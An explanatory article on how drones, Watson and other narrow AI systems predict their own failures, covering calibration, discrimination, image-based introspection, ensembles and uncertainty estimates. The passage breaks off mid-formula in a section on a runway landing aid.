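# How drones and other narrow AI systems predict their own failures, and why this is not human self-awareness

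## What it means for a machine to predict its own failure

A drone that flies itself through a forest has to locate the trees. Its software turns the camera image into a rough map of what lies ahead, and a planner relies on that map to pick a path through the gaps. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) points out that overexposed images and heavy motion blur can both confound a vision system. The planner will then choose among gaps that do not exist. Some drones carry additional software that estimates how likely the map is to be wrong. If the estimated chance of error is high, the drone can do something safer than follow the map.

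Some cars, robot arms and scientific models have components of the same kind. Engineers call this ability artificial metacognition or introspection, and occasionally self-awareness. These machines are narrow AI systems, meaning each does one task or a small family of tasks, such as flying around obstacles. The *base system* is the part whose failures are being predicted, such as the drone's vision software or its flight controller. The *failure predictor* estimates whether the base system will fail. Often these are two separate programs aboard one machine, so the phrase "its own failure" is slightly inaccurate. In other designs, a single network produces both an answer and an estimate of how uncertain that answer is.

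### Monitoring and control

The terms for this kind of self-monitoring come from psychology. In the 1970s, John Flavell brought "metacognition" into developmental psychology to describe what people know about their own thinking and how they keep track of it. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) then gave the idea a structure simple enough to apply to machines. It splits a mind into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta-level. Information flowing up to the meta-level is called monitoring, and information flowing down is called control, which can start, continue or stop an action. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset, with one end for listening and the other for speaking.

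Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to control what one does next. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it similarly but, drawing on Flavell, adds a system's knowledge of its own abilities and limits. The paper's framework deliberately covers what a system can do, not how it does it, so it does not exclude machines.

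Monitoring alone does not meet the definition. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but cannot affect it. A failure predictor is spylike in this sense if it only writes its estimates to a log that engineers read after a crash.

Both halves are easy to see in Watson, the computer that IBM built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* and that beat two champions in 2011. On *Jeopardy!* a right answer adds the clue's dollar value to a player's score and a wrong one subtracts it. Players can choose not to answer an ordinary clue, so they need to judge how likely they are to be right before pressing the buzzer. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how the machine did this. Each of its many language-processing components attached a confidence to its own output, and a machine-learning method combined these into one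 figure for the final answer. Watson had to do all this in about three seconds on average, while the host read out the clue. According to *Knowing what it knows* (Lenchner, 2011), training on thousands of old questions had made it possible to relate the figure to an estimated probability of being right.

To control when it buzzed, Watson used a threshold, normally near 50%, and tried to buzz only when its confidence was higher. With confidence *c* and a clue worth *D* dollars, answering changes the score on average by *cD* − (1 − *c*)*D*, or (2*c* − 1)*D*, which is positive only if *c* is above one half. But a higher score does not always mean a better chance of winning. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013) admit in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* that they had no analysis showing 50% to be optimal, and their later simulations favoured a lower threshold early in the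 game.

Watson's confidence threshold for buzzing could change greatly near the end of a game. In one practice match, Watson had $28,000 before the last ordinary clue, worth $800, and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. The best threshold was zero. A correct answer would secure the win, and a wrong one would leave Watson no worse off than silence, because in either case the nearest rival still had to answer correctly to stay in contention. Lenchner explains that in other positions, where a wrong answer was the only way to lose, Watson would not buzz at any level of confidence. The same confidence could therefore lead to opposite actions. A machine needs a separate rule for acting on its estimate of failure, and either the estimate or the rule can be good while the other is bad.

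In Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming suggests that Watson may embody a form of metacognition, and adds that it reached its rating faster than the human champions reached theirs. But Watson rated an answer after finding it. According to Nelson and Narens, who had used *Jeopardy!* as an example two decades earlier, a person can judge quickly and fairly accurately that an answer is in memory before retrieving it.

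### What exactly will fail, and by when

Watson estimated both its confidence in each answer and its chance of winning from the current state of the game. Tesauro and colleagues built separate models for the second estimate and tuned them over millions of simulated games. Once Watson's lead is big enough, a wrong answer doesn't affect whether it wins, so its confidence in an answer can be low while its estimated chance of winning is high.

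Robot failure predictors forecast different kinds of failure. One may forecast an error in a single component, such as a tree in the wrong place on the map. Another may forecast a physical failure, such as a collision, a fall or a loss of stability. A third may forecast the outcome of a whole mission, such as whether a drone will finish its survey and return home. "Likelihood of crashing" accurately describes only some of these forecasts. For example, the forest drone of Daftry and colleagues produces a score for the chance that its vision software will misjudge which paths are clear, not the chance that the drone will crash. These failures can occur separately. A drone can misplace a tree that is well off its route and fly on unharmed. It can map every tree correctly and still crash because a motor stops. It can also avoid any damage but fail its mission because its battery runs out.

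*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) puts the link between perception errors and collisions into a formula:

p(*f* | *z*) = ∫ p(*f* | φ) p(φ | *z*) dφ

Here *z* is the camera image, *f* is a navigation failure such as a collision, and φ stands for image features that indicate sources of perception error, such as a textureless surface. Estimating the probability of a collision directly from the image is hard. The formula splits the problem into two easier steps, which are to identify the sources of error in the image and to estimate how often such sources lead to a collision.

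A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the vision software misjudges 20% of scenes of a certain type, a misjudgement leads to a collision 5% of the time, and the drone hits something 0.1% of the time even when its map is right. The chance of a collision is then 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. An engineer who counts every misjudged scene as a failure could correctly report a 20% risk for this drone, while one who counts only collisions could correctly report a 1% risk.

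Someone has to define failure before a system can be trained to predict it. Daftry and colleagues allow any measure of performance that suits the task. For a classifier with two possible answers, the measure can be whether the answer was wrong. For software that labels every pixel of an image, it can be the share of pixels labeled correctly. Physical failures need definitions too. A drone team has to decide whether a hard landing with a cracked propeller counts as a crash, and whether a precautionary landing counts as a failed mission. Two teams that decide differently will train different predictors on the same flights, and nobody can sensibly compare their figures.

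A forecast also needs a *horizon*, meaning how far ahead it looks, in seconds, metres or a whole mission. If a drone has a one in a thousand chance of crashing in any given minute, and the minutes are independent, its risk is about 1% over ten minutes and about 45% over ten hours. The drone is the same in both cases, so a risk means very little without a horizon. The forest drone judges candidate paths five metres long, so a high score for one image doesn't predict whether the drone will still be in the air an hour later.

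### When a forecast is right

Once failure and horizon are fixed, a yes-or-no forecast can turn out in four ways.

| | The base system would have failed | The base system would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Missed failure | Correct silence |

A *false alarm* is a predicted failure that would not have happened. A *missed failure* is one that the predictor did not flag in time. An alarm a tenth of a second before impact is usually no more useful than no alarm. For Watson, silence on a clue it would have answered correctly was a false alarm, and a wrong answer after buzzing was a missed failure. If a drone stops because of an alarm, nobody sees what would have happened had it flown on, so it is hard to tell whether the alarm was right.

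Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more failures but produces more false alarms. Whether a missed failure or a false alarm is worse depends on the machine. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2015) consider a self-driving car that must choose between stopping and going when it is unsure whether something is in the way. Driving into a pedestrian is far worse than stopping needlessly, so the car should stop even if the chance of an obstacle is modest. For an emergency brake that assists a human driver, they consider a needless emergency stop worse than a missed chance to brake.

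Many failure predictors give a probability instead of a plain alarm, and one can then ask whether the probabilities are honest. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In symbols,

P(failure | stated risk = *p*) = *p*

for every value of *p* that the predictor uses. Of the flights with a stated risk of 10%, about 10% should fail. This is a property of many forecasts taken together, and one crash after a stated risk of 1% proves nothing either way. Watson missed the mark slightly: Tesauro and colleagues found it somewhat overconfident around 50%, so that fewer than half of those answers were right. People can do much worse. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students studied each item until they were sure of recalling it, and then recalled 49%.

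A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the predictions into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Humt, Lee and Triebel (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection*, started with an image classifier that was right 93.3% of the time and had a calibration error of 4.57%. After they adjusted how it computed its confidence, the calibration error fell to 0.18% and accuracy rose slightly to 93.6%. Calibration improved far more than accuracy, which means engineers can work on it separately from skill at the task.

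A predictor can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which drones to keep on the ground. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 flights and 10 end in a crash. A predictor that gives every flight a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish the 10 flights that crash from the rest. It lacks *discrimination*, which is how well a score separates the cases that fail from those that do not.

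A second predictor for the same fleet might give 40 flights a 20% risk of crashing and the other 960 a risk of about 0.2%. If eight of the 40 crash, along with two of the rest, this predictor is calibrated too, but it also lets an operator avoid eight of the ten crashes by grounding 40 flights, 32 of which would have been safe. Discrimination is also possible without calibration. If all the second predictor's figures were divided by ten, it would still rank the flights in the same order but would understate every risk tenfold. An operator could still use those figures to choose which drones to inspect first, but it would be dangerous to use them to decide whether a flight is safe enough to make.

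Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the value of discrimination with two imaginary quiz machines, each able to answer 40% of all questions correctly. One has perfect confidence estimates and the other has meaningless ones. If each answers only the half of the questions on which its confidence is highest, the machine with perfect estimates gets 80% of them right, since all its correct answers fall in that half. The other still gets 40%. Both machines have the same accuracy across all questions, so the difference comes entirely from how well their confidence estimates separate correct answers from wrong ones.

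### How "introspection" entered robotics

Daftry and colleagues credit Morris (2007) with introducing the concept of introspection to robotics. In *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*, Morris worked with robots for mines, tunnels and caves, where failing hardware, unexpected disturbances and false assumptions in the software could leave a robot with ambiguous information about its own state. His framework monitored the robot's operating state to help it decide what to do. From 2013, Grimmett, Triebel, Posner and their co-workers used the word more narrowly, calling a classifier introspective if it attaches suitable confidence to whatever it meets, so that it makes mistakes only when its uncertainty is high. Daftry and colleagues define introspection in a footnote, where a person contemplates thoughts or feelings but a robot contemplates only "its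 current state". Earlier work on perception had judged a classifier's reliability from its output, whereas they set out to judge it from the image alone.

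## Predicting failure from the camera image

A popular story about a drone that foresees its own crash comes from the forest drone of Daftry and colleagues, a small quadrotor with one camera facing forward and another facing down. It streams the forward images to a computer on the ground, which maps the surroundings, plans a path and sends it back. A single camera cannot measure distance directly, so the software compares successive images as the drone moves. A nearby tree shifts further across the picture than a distant one, and the software works out the distance from the size of the shift.

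Estimating distance from how trees shift between images fails in some well-known situations. When the drone turns on the spot, near and far trees shift by the same amount, so the shift doesn't reveal their distance. When sunlight floods the image, little detail is left to compare. Daftry and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate every condition a robot will meet, so instead of writing a test for each known problem, they trained a second program on examples to recognise troublesome images.

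### A better sensor as teacher

The training required thousands of images, each scored for how well the vision software had performed on it. Scoring hours of video by hand would have taken far too long, so the team mounted a better sensor, a stereo camera, on the drone to produce the scores. A stereo camera has two lenses a known distance apart that photograph the scene at the same moment, so it can measure distance even when the drone is still. During the data-collection flights, the team ran one version of the system with the single camera and another with the stereo camera, and treated the stereo result as correct.

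The planner chooses among 78 candidate paths. For each image, the one-camera and stereo versions each labeled every path as clear or leading to a collision. The image's score was the share of paths that the one-camera version labeled correctly, judged against the stereo version, so agreement on 70 of the 78 gave a score of about 0.9. This score isn't affected by mapping errors that make no difference to the flight, such as a wrong distance to a tree that no path comes near. *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight* (Saxena, 2017), a later thesis on the same drone, describes a cruder method that counts an image as a failure if the two sets of labels differ too much.

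The team collected 60,000 images in summer and winter, in several places and in different light. They trained the predictor on 50,000 and kept 10,000 for testing. They kept whole stretches of video together instead of dividing the images at random, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. A random split would have put near-copies of the test images into the training set and made the predictor look better than it was.

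The drone no longer needs the stereo camera after training, but the predictor can only learn about errors that the stereo camera reveals. Glare that ruins the single camera's image may well ruin the stereo images too, and then comparing them means little. Saxena defends the choice by arguing that a stereo camera gives the best distance measurements available outdoors without a map made in advance.

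### From image to score

The predictor is a neural network with two branches. One takes the still image, and the other takes the optical flow, which records how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved between frames. The flow makes it obvious when the drone is spinning, even though a still image can look good at that moment. The branches then join to reduce the video to a list of numbers. A support vector machine, a simpler learning method that gives each number a weight, turns the list into a score between 0 and 1. Higher scores mean less reliable vision.

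Because 60,000 images is a small dataset for a network of this size, the team first trained the still-image branch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the motion branch on about 20,000 video clips of people doing things. They then trained the network on the forest images.

The predictor's only input is the camera image. It does not use the map, the candidate paths or the vision software's internal calculations, and its only connection with that software is through the marks used in training. The predictor can therefore reject an image before the vision software has finished processing it, and the same training procedure works for vision software of any design.

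The score concerns errors in vision and is not the chance of a crash, as figures from the later thesis show. Saxena carried the drone through the same kind of forest and recorded about 17,000 images, whose scores averaged about 0.32. In flight, the drone covered more than 1,200 metres on average at 1.5 metres per second before a pilot had to step in. The network produced two scores a second, or about 1,600 over that distance. If 0.32 had been the chance of a crash each time, the drone would rarely have lasted five seconds.

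The score might still be a fair estimate of how often the vision software fails, but neither Daftry and colleagues nor Saxena reports testing its calibration.

The marks also treat all mistakes alike, although some are much more dangerous than others. An image that makes the software call ten clear paths blocked gets the same mark as one that makes it call ten blocked paths clear. *Robust Monocular Flight in Cluttered Outdoor Environments* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes both kinds of mistake for the same drone. If the software places a tree too close, the drone swerves unnecessarily and loses a little time. If it places a tree too far away, the drone may hit it.

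The predictor grades the image that the drone has just taken, without simulating any flight. Popular Science's *Robots Are Getting A Sense Of Self-Doubt* incorrectly said that an algorithm would have to predict from the objects in the picture "if its next action will cause a crash", and that the drone would have to imagine the future. The researchers' own publicity may have contributed to this misunderstanding. *Towards Scalable Visual Navigation of Micro Aerial Vehicles* (Daftry, 2016) illustrates the idea with the words "I think I might fail."

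### Testing the score on recorded images

To find out whether the score picks out the right images, Daftry and colleagues sorted the test images from most to least reliable according to the predictor. They then kept only the best part of the list and measured the average distance error in the maps made from those images. Suppose four images have errors of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 4 metres. The average is 1.5 metres. A perfect predictor would discard the last image first and bring the average down to about 0.67 metres, while random discarding would leave it at 1.5 metres on average. Repeating this for every possible cut-off gives a curve of error against the share of images kept. (The paper calls this share the "failure rate", which is confusing, because it defines the failure rate as the share of images on which the system declines to answer.)

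The predictor did much better than chance, though not perfectly. It also did better than a score based on the vision software's own estimate of its uncertainty, even though that estimate comes from inside the system. For each pixel, the software calculates a variance, which is large when the distance is in doubt, and the team averaged the variance over the image to get the score. The team's explanation for the result is that the variance reflects only particular kinds of error.

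They repeated the test with two other programs for estimating distance. With the less accurate one, the internal uncertainty estimate was hardly better than chance, while the image-based predictor still worked well. A program that estimates distance badly can also estimate its own uncertainty badly. The result applies only to one simple measure of uncertainty, not to ensembles of networks or to novelty detection. The team expected that combining the image-based score with an internal one would work better than either alone.

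### What happened in the forest

In flight, a score above 0.5 triggered an emergency manoeuvre. The drone left its planned path and moved sideways, up or down without turning, for three seconds or until the score improved. It then resumed normal planning. The team chose these movements to suit this particular vision software. Moving without turning makes near and far trees shift by different amounts in the image again, and trying several directions may move the camera out of the glare.

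The test flights took place in a dense forest near Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The drone flew at 1.5 metres per second on a light tether, which federal regulations required. A pilot watched and took over only when the drone would otherwise have crashed. With the predictor, the drone averaged more than 1,000 metres between interventions.

It is harder to tell how much of that was due to the predictor. A bar chart in the paper compares the distances in denser and sparser forest but gives no figures. The best available baseline comes from the earlier flights, in which Daftry and colleagues flew the drone without the predictor and averaged 580 metres. In dense forest, this was about six times as far as a drone that reacted to each image without planning ahead. Popular Science reported that introspection let the drone fly "more than twice as long", but the increase from 580 to 1,000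 metres is only about 70%, and the two figures come from separate series of flights. According to Daftry and colleagues, the benefit was larger where the trees were denser.

The drone raised alarms at overexposed images, during sharp turns and over open ground of a kind missing from its training data. These alarms seem sensible, but nobody measured true distances during the test flights, so the team could not count how many were false. In his thesis, Daftry accepts such "ghost failures" in order to miss fewer real ones. Some of the benefit may also have come from the manoeuvre itself. A one-camera system needs sideways movement to measure distance, so even a badly timed alarm could have improved the map.

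The emergency manoeuvres were the same whatever had gone wrong. Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (2017), in *Learning robust failure response for autonomous vision based flight*, had the drone learn which manoeuvre to use. There were four options: move left, move right, turn left and turn right. To gather examples, the researchers carried the drone through the forest for about 20 kilometres. Whenever the predictor raised an alarm they carried out one of the four manoeuvres and recorded whether the alarm stopped. Saxena gives the details of how the drone used these examples. One support vector machine learned from the manoeuvres that had worked and another from those that had not. For a new image *x*, the drone chose the manoeuvre *y* with the highest ratio

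p₊(*y* | *x*) / p₋(*y* | *x*)

where p₊ comes from the first machine and p₋ from the second. The best choice is a manoeuvre that resembles past successes and does not resemble past failures.

In flight, the drone recovered from 66% of alarms when it chose manoeuvres this way, against 43% when it chose at random. Recovery meant only that the predictor's own score fell below the alarm level, not that the map was right again. When a manoeuvre did not work, the drone landed where it was, and Saxena did not count the landing as an intervention. The learned choices failed 56 times in flight tests that covered about 6 kilometres in all, so the drone could average over 1,200 metres between interventions and still make many unplanned landings.

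Saxena then had the drone act before an alarm, carrying out any manoeuvre that was likely to improve the score noticeably. This raised the average distance from 1,232 to 1,318 metres. But each average comes from roughly 4 kilometres of flight and about three interventions, too few to show that either method is better. The drone also has no memory of what it has just passed, so it could fly past a tree on its left, receive an alarm and move left into the tree. Saxena acknowledges this weakness in the thesis, and no way of choosing manoeuvres from a single image can fix it.

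### Where the error is and which way it goes

A single score for a whole image doesn't show a planner where the software is likely to be wrong. If the likely errors are in the left half of the picture, the drone could keep to the right. *IVOA* (introspective vision for obstacle avoidance; Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) predicts where in the image errors are likely for a small wheeled robot. In the forest, the predictor had learned from stereo vision. IVOA instead learned to predict the failures of stereo vision, using a Kinect, an infrared depth sensor, as its reference.

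For each point on a grid of floor in front of the robot, the stereo software and the Kinect each classified the floor as clear or blocked. Comparing the two gave one of four results: the software correctly reported an obstacle, correctly reported clear floor, reported an obstacle that was not there, or missed one that was. Rabiee and Biswas cut out the small square of the image around each point and labelled it with the result. They collected about 6 million squares by driving the robot for 1.4 kilometres, indoors and outdoors. They then trained a network to predict the result from the square alone. The network can mark where in a new image the robot is likely to report a false obstacle or miss a real one, so a planner can treat the two errors very differently.

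Averaged over the four results, the network was right about 90% of the time. It also estimated how uncertain it was about each square, and when the researchers ignored the most uncertain 30%, its accuracy rose above 96%. They then grouped the predicted failures by appearance and found two main causes: reflections and glare, and dark stripes at the foot of walls. An engineer could use this list to repair the vision software itself.

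Only a few robots in a fleet would need the expensive sensor, because the others can use a copy of the trained network. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect used as the teacher, so the researchers could collect outdoor data only when there was little sunlight. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) later developed the approach into a general theory, in which any redundancy in the robot's data can serve as the teacher. Measurements of the same scene by different sensors and at different moments should agree, so a disagreement means that something has gone wrong. The robot can collect these disagreements as training examples where it works.

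### From perception errors to failed journeys

*Competence-Aware Path Planning*, whose formula appeared in the previous section, uses the link between vision errors and navigation failures on a real robot. The robot has a map of places joined by routes, each with an expected travel time and a probability of getting through. A network with the same design as the one in *IVOA* finds the parts of the image where distance estimates are likely to be wrong. Two more networks, trained on images taken shortly before a person had to intervene, use only those parts to estimate whether the robot is about to fail. One processes all the suspicious parts together and the other processes each separately. The robot accepts a warning only if both networks predict failure.

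The robot updates its estimate for a route every time it travels along it. The rule is easiest to follow in odds, where a probability *p* becomes *p* / (1 − *p*):

new odds of failure = old odds × odds from the latest images ÷ starting odds

Suppose the robot starts by giving every route a 1% chance of failure, and the images from its first trip on one route raise the estimate to 20%. If the images from a second trip also give 20% on their own, the combined odds become 0.25 × 0.25 ÷ (1/99), or about 6.2, and the estimate rises to 86%. Two mild warnings add up to a strong one because each is far above the starting level. But the rule counts every trip as independent evidence. If the same glass door caused both warnings, the second adds much less information, and 86% is too high.

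*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* compares this robot with one that learns only by counting its past failures on each route. The robots completed the following shares of their journeys.

| Setting | Journeys | Predicting from images | Counting past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Whole floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated town | 100 | 97% | 83% |

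A robot that predicts failure from the camera image can avoid a dangerous route the first time it sees it, while a robot that counts past failures has to fail somewhere before it can avoid the place. This difference matters a great deal if the failure is a collision. The real-world samples are small, but the simulation results support the same conclusion.

The researchers also trained a network to predict the chance of a failed journey directly from the whole image, without first looking for errors in vision. It worked about as well as the full system in the environment where it had trained, but much worse in a new one. Crashes are rare and expensive, so there are few examples to learn from, and a network with few examples tends to memorise the places where they happened. Errors in distance estimates are common, and a blank wall causes them in any building.

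### Learning from human drivers

A failure predictor for a self-driving car can also learn from a human driver. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained one network to choose steering and speed from video of Swiss roads, and a second to predict when the first would fail. They counted a failure when the first network's choice differed too much from the human driver's, by at least 10 degrees of steering or 5 km/h under the loosest definition. The second network gave a warning if it predicted a failure within the next two seconds.

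The researchers divided their recordings into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first, trained the failure predictor on the second, and tested both on the third. A network performs unusually well on the examples it was trained on, so a predictor trained on those same examples would have too few failures to learn from and would underestimate how often the network fails.

The researchers tested the predictor by having a human take over at the moments it rated riskiest. When the human drove a quarter of the time, this arrangement was 154% safer, by the researchers' measure, than one in which the human took over at regular intervals for the same total time. Under their strictest definition of failure, with limits of 5 degrees or 2 km/h, the gain was only 19%. They suspect that small random variations in human driving mask the real failures when the limits are so tight.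 The predictor also beat a method based on the driving network's own uncertainty, as the forest predictor had.

These results need a large qualification, because part of what the predictor learned was to recognise junctions. Hecker and colleagues found that the driving network failed most at junctions, partly because it had no information about where the car was going. If it turned left where the human had turned right, that counted as a failure, although both turns may have been safe. The tests also used only recordings, so no driver had to react to a warning, and two seconds is not long for someone who has stopped paying attention.

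Actual takeovers, which engineers call disengagements, are closer to what one wants to predict. *LaND* (2020) describes a robot that learns from them. Its network takes the current image and a series of planned actions, and predicts the probability of a takeover after each action. From the same image, it can predict a high risk for going straight and a low risk for turning, whereas the forest drone had a single score for both. *ReAP* (2026) takes a similar approach, which its subtitle calls "Action-Conditioned Risk Prediction".

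Takeovers are rare, so in *LaND* half of the examples in each round of training end in one. This helps the network learn what takeovers look like, but because a person takes over far less often in ordinary driving, its raw probabilities will probably be too high. They can still be used to tell which action is safer.

A person may take over from a machine that was not about to fail, because they are nervous or want to go somewhere else. *DRARL* (2025) presents a method that sorts disengagements by cause before a driving system learns from them. In one test on takeovers that the driving system had not caused, the method correctly identified 568 of 600 video frames. Without such sorting, a predictor learns to forecast the safety driver's habits along with the car's failures.

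### Unfamiliar failures and changed software

All these predictors learn from recorded failures, and they are weakest when a new failure looks different from those. The robot with the route map correctly predicted more than 70% of its navigation failures in an unfamiliar simulated town. Most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very unlike anything in the training data. The forest drone raised alarms over unfamiliar open ground, but nothing in its training guarantees this, and an unfamiliar image can get a low score as easily as a high one. Some failures, such as a motor about to stop, don't show up in the forward camera's image.

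One recent response is to use vision-language models, which are trained on huge collections of pictures and text that cover far more kinds of scene than any one robot encounters. *Guardian* (2025) applies such a model to robot arms. The model describes the scene at the start and end of an action, then reasons in writing about whether the action succeeded, so its mistakes can be traced to the step where they began. A study of 300 samples from three benchmarks found that 75%, 68% and 93% of the wrong verdicts started with a faulty description of the images, and the rest with faulty reasoning. Wider knowledge does not help much if the model misreads the picture, which is the same problem it is meant to catch in other systems. *Guardian* also judges actions after they have happened. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) examines the harder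 question of whether general-purpose models can warn a moving robot in time.

The other weakness appears when engineers change the base system. Rabiee and Biswas trained their predictor separately for two stereo programs and compared the results on the same scene. Both programs mistook a reflection on the floor for a hole, but only one failed to detect a blank wall. The predictor was right about each program, but only because it had trained on that program's own mistakes. If an engineer replaced the weaker program with the better one and kept the old predictor, the robot would get a false alarm at every blank wall. If the engineer replaced the better program with the weaker one, the robot would get no warning before driving into a blank wall. Daftry and colleagues call their approach system-agnostic, which is true of the training procedure, but each trained predictor is specific to the version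 of the system it was trained on.

A predictor that used data from inside the vision software might need less retraining. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) proposes separate reliability tests on each module's intermediate results, which can also help identify the faulty module. In principle, an engineer who replaces one module then has to revise only the tests that depend on it. But someone has to design tests for each system, and judging the image alone was meant to avoid that work.

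Retraining an image-based predictor requires collecting new failures with the better sensor. Saxena found only 825 failures while carrying the drone 20 kilometres through the forest, and points out that they become rarer as the vision software improves. Each improvement can therefore make the old predictor outdated and the examples for training a new one harder to find.

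## Reading confidence and uncertainty inside the system

Instead of judging the camera image, engineers can predict failures from numbers that the base system already produces, such as the probability it assigns to its own answer. These numbers change automatically when engineers change the software, and several of them require no recorded failures. They are not always better, as the forest drone's variance score showed, and much depends on what kind of uncertainty a number measures.

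### The probability of the top answer

A network that sorts images into classes first produces a raw score *z* for each class. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The simplest failure score is one minus the highest of these probabilities. If a drone's classifier gives raw scores of 4 for "clear path", 2 for "tree" and 1 for "wire", the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the estimated chance of a wrong answer is 16%. This takes almost no extra computation, and Humt and colleagues showed that engineers can calibrate it very well on images like those in the training set.

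The probabilities can mislead when an image belongs to none of the three classes, because they only compare those classes with each other. Suppose the camera picks up a kite. The probabilities still have to add up to one, but they need not be near a third each. If the kite happens to double the raw scores, to 8, 4 and 2, the network gives "clear path" a probability of 98%.

During training, a classifier learns boundaries between its classes. Its top probability mostly reflects how far an image lies from those boundaries. An image unlike anything in the training set can still lie far from all of them, which is one way a classifier can be confident and wrong.

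### Disagreement among several networks

Engineers can train several networks for the same job, each from a different random start and on a slightly different selection of the data. Where there were plenty of examples, the networks give similar outputs. Where there were few, nothing forces them to agree. Such a group is an ensemble, and the usual measure of its disagreement is the variance of the outputs *f*₁ to *f*ₙ around their mean *m*:

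Var(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *m*)²

An early use on a drone comes from Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*. Their small quadrotor learned by trial and error to fly around an obstacle. To learn what leads to a collision it had to have some collisions, and the researchers wanted those to be slow ones. Each network in the ensemble took the current image and a planned series of velocities, and produced a raw score for a collision within the next 1.5 seconds. The drone combined the scores into a deliberately pessimistic risk:

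risk = *L*(*m* + λ√Var(*f*)), where *L*(*y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*y*))

The function *L* turns a raw score into a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much disagreement among the networks raises the risk. If five networks all give a raw score of −3, the variance is zero and the risk is about 5%. If they instead give −6, −5, −3, −1 and 0, the mean is still −3, but the square root of the variance is about 2.3. With λ = 2, the risk rises to 83%. The formula is meant to make the drone respond to uncertainty as it would to danger, and its output is not a calibrated probability.

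The planner multiplied this risk by the square of the speed and added the result to each plan's total penalty. When the networks disagreed, slow plans had lower total penalties than fast ones, so the drone slowed down without a separate rule for slowing down.

In tests with a real quadrotor and one obstacle, the drone had substantially fewer collisions during training when it took disagreement into account, especially at higher speeds. (A pilot stepped in before most serious crashes, and the researchers counted each intervention as a collision.) It also took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 metres per second. In simulation, Kahn and colleagues replaced the disagreement with a constant to check whether the extra term simply made the drone more cautious everywhere. Small constants did not improve safety, and a large one made the drone safer but much slower. So the ensemble was helping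 the drone fly more cautiously in the situations that required it.

Ensembles require a lot of computation because every network has to run on every image. The simulated drone used 50 networks, but the real one could run only five in the time available. The researchers supplemented them with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and compares the results. Dropout takes little computation but tends to underestimate uncertainty. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related way to reduce computation for robot arms, which replaces separate networks with small changes to one trained network's parameters.

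Agreement between networks does not prove that their answer is right, because networks that share a design and most of their training data can make the same mistake.

### Noise and missing data

A prediction can be uncertain because of noise or because the network lacks relevant training data. Engineers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty. It occurs when the image is blurred, for example, or when a wire is too thin for the camera to resolve. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, occurs when the image is sharp but the network wasn't trained on wires. More training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

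An average probability can hide whether uncertainty comes from an unclear image or from a lack of data. Five networks might each put the chance of a collision at 50% because the image is too blurred to tell. Another five might put it at 5%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 95% because the scene is new and each network generalizes differently from its training. Both groups average 50%, so only the disagreement within the second group shows that it lacks data.

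A network can also learn to predict the size of its own error. Instead of a single value, it outputs a best guess μ and an expected error σ. For a true value *y*, training then minimises

loss = (*y* − μ)² / 2σ² + ln σ

The first term penalizes a network that gives a small σ and makes a large error. The second keeps it from giving a huge σ every time. Together they make the loss lowest when σ equals the size of the error. If a guess is 4 pixels off, the loss is 8.0 with σ = 1, 1.9 with σ = 4, and 2.8 with σ = 16.

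This works well for noise. The network makes large errors on blurred training images, so it learns to give blurred images a large σ. But Kahn and colleagues point out that the network trains only on the examples it has. Training never penalizes it for giving a small σ to unfamiliar inputs, so its σ for them could be anything.

### A landing system that checks its own geometry

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-based aircraft landing aid that uses such an error output. The network locates the four corners of the runway in the image and gives a σ for each coordinate. A second program then calculates the aircraft's position from where the corners appear.

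On 1,261 test images, versions of the network were off by 0.5 to 0.8 pixels on average, and their predicted errors were close to the real ones. The version the researchers examined most closely was slightly overconfident, and they suggest enlarging every σ by about 20% to correct this. These results apply to images resembling the training set. On other images, the researchers expect the network may be badly wrong and still give a small σ, so they added a check that doesn't rely on its confidence alone.

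The idea comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use surplus satellites to catch a faulty one. The true size and shape of the runway are known in advance. Once the system has found the aircraft position that best fits the four predicted corners, it calculates where the corners should appear from that position. It then compares these with the network's predictions. If *r* is the remaining difference for a coordinate, the test adds up roughly

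*T* = Σ (*r*ᵢ / σᵢ)²

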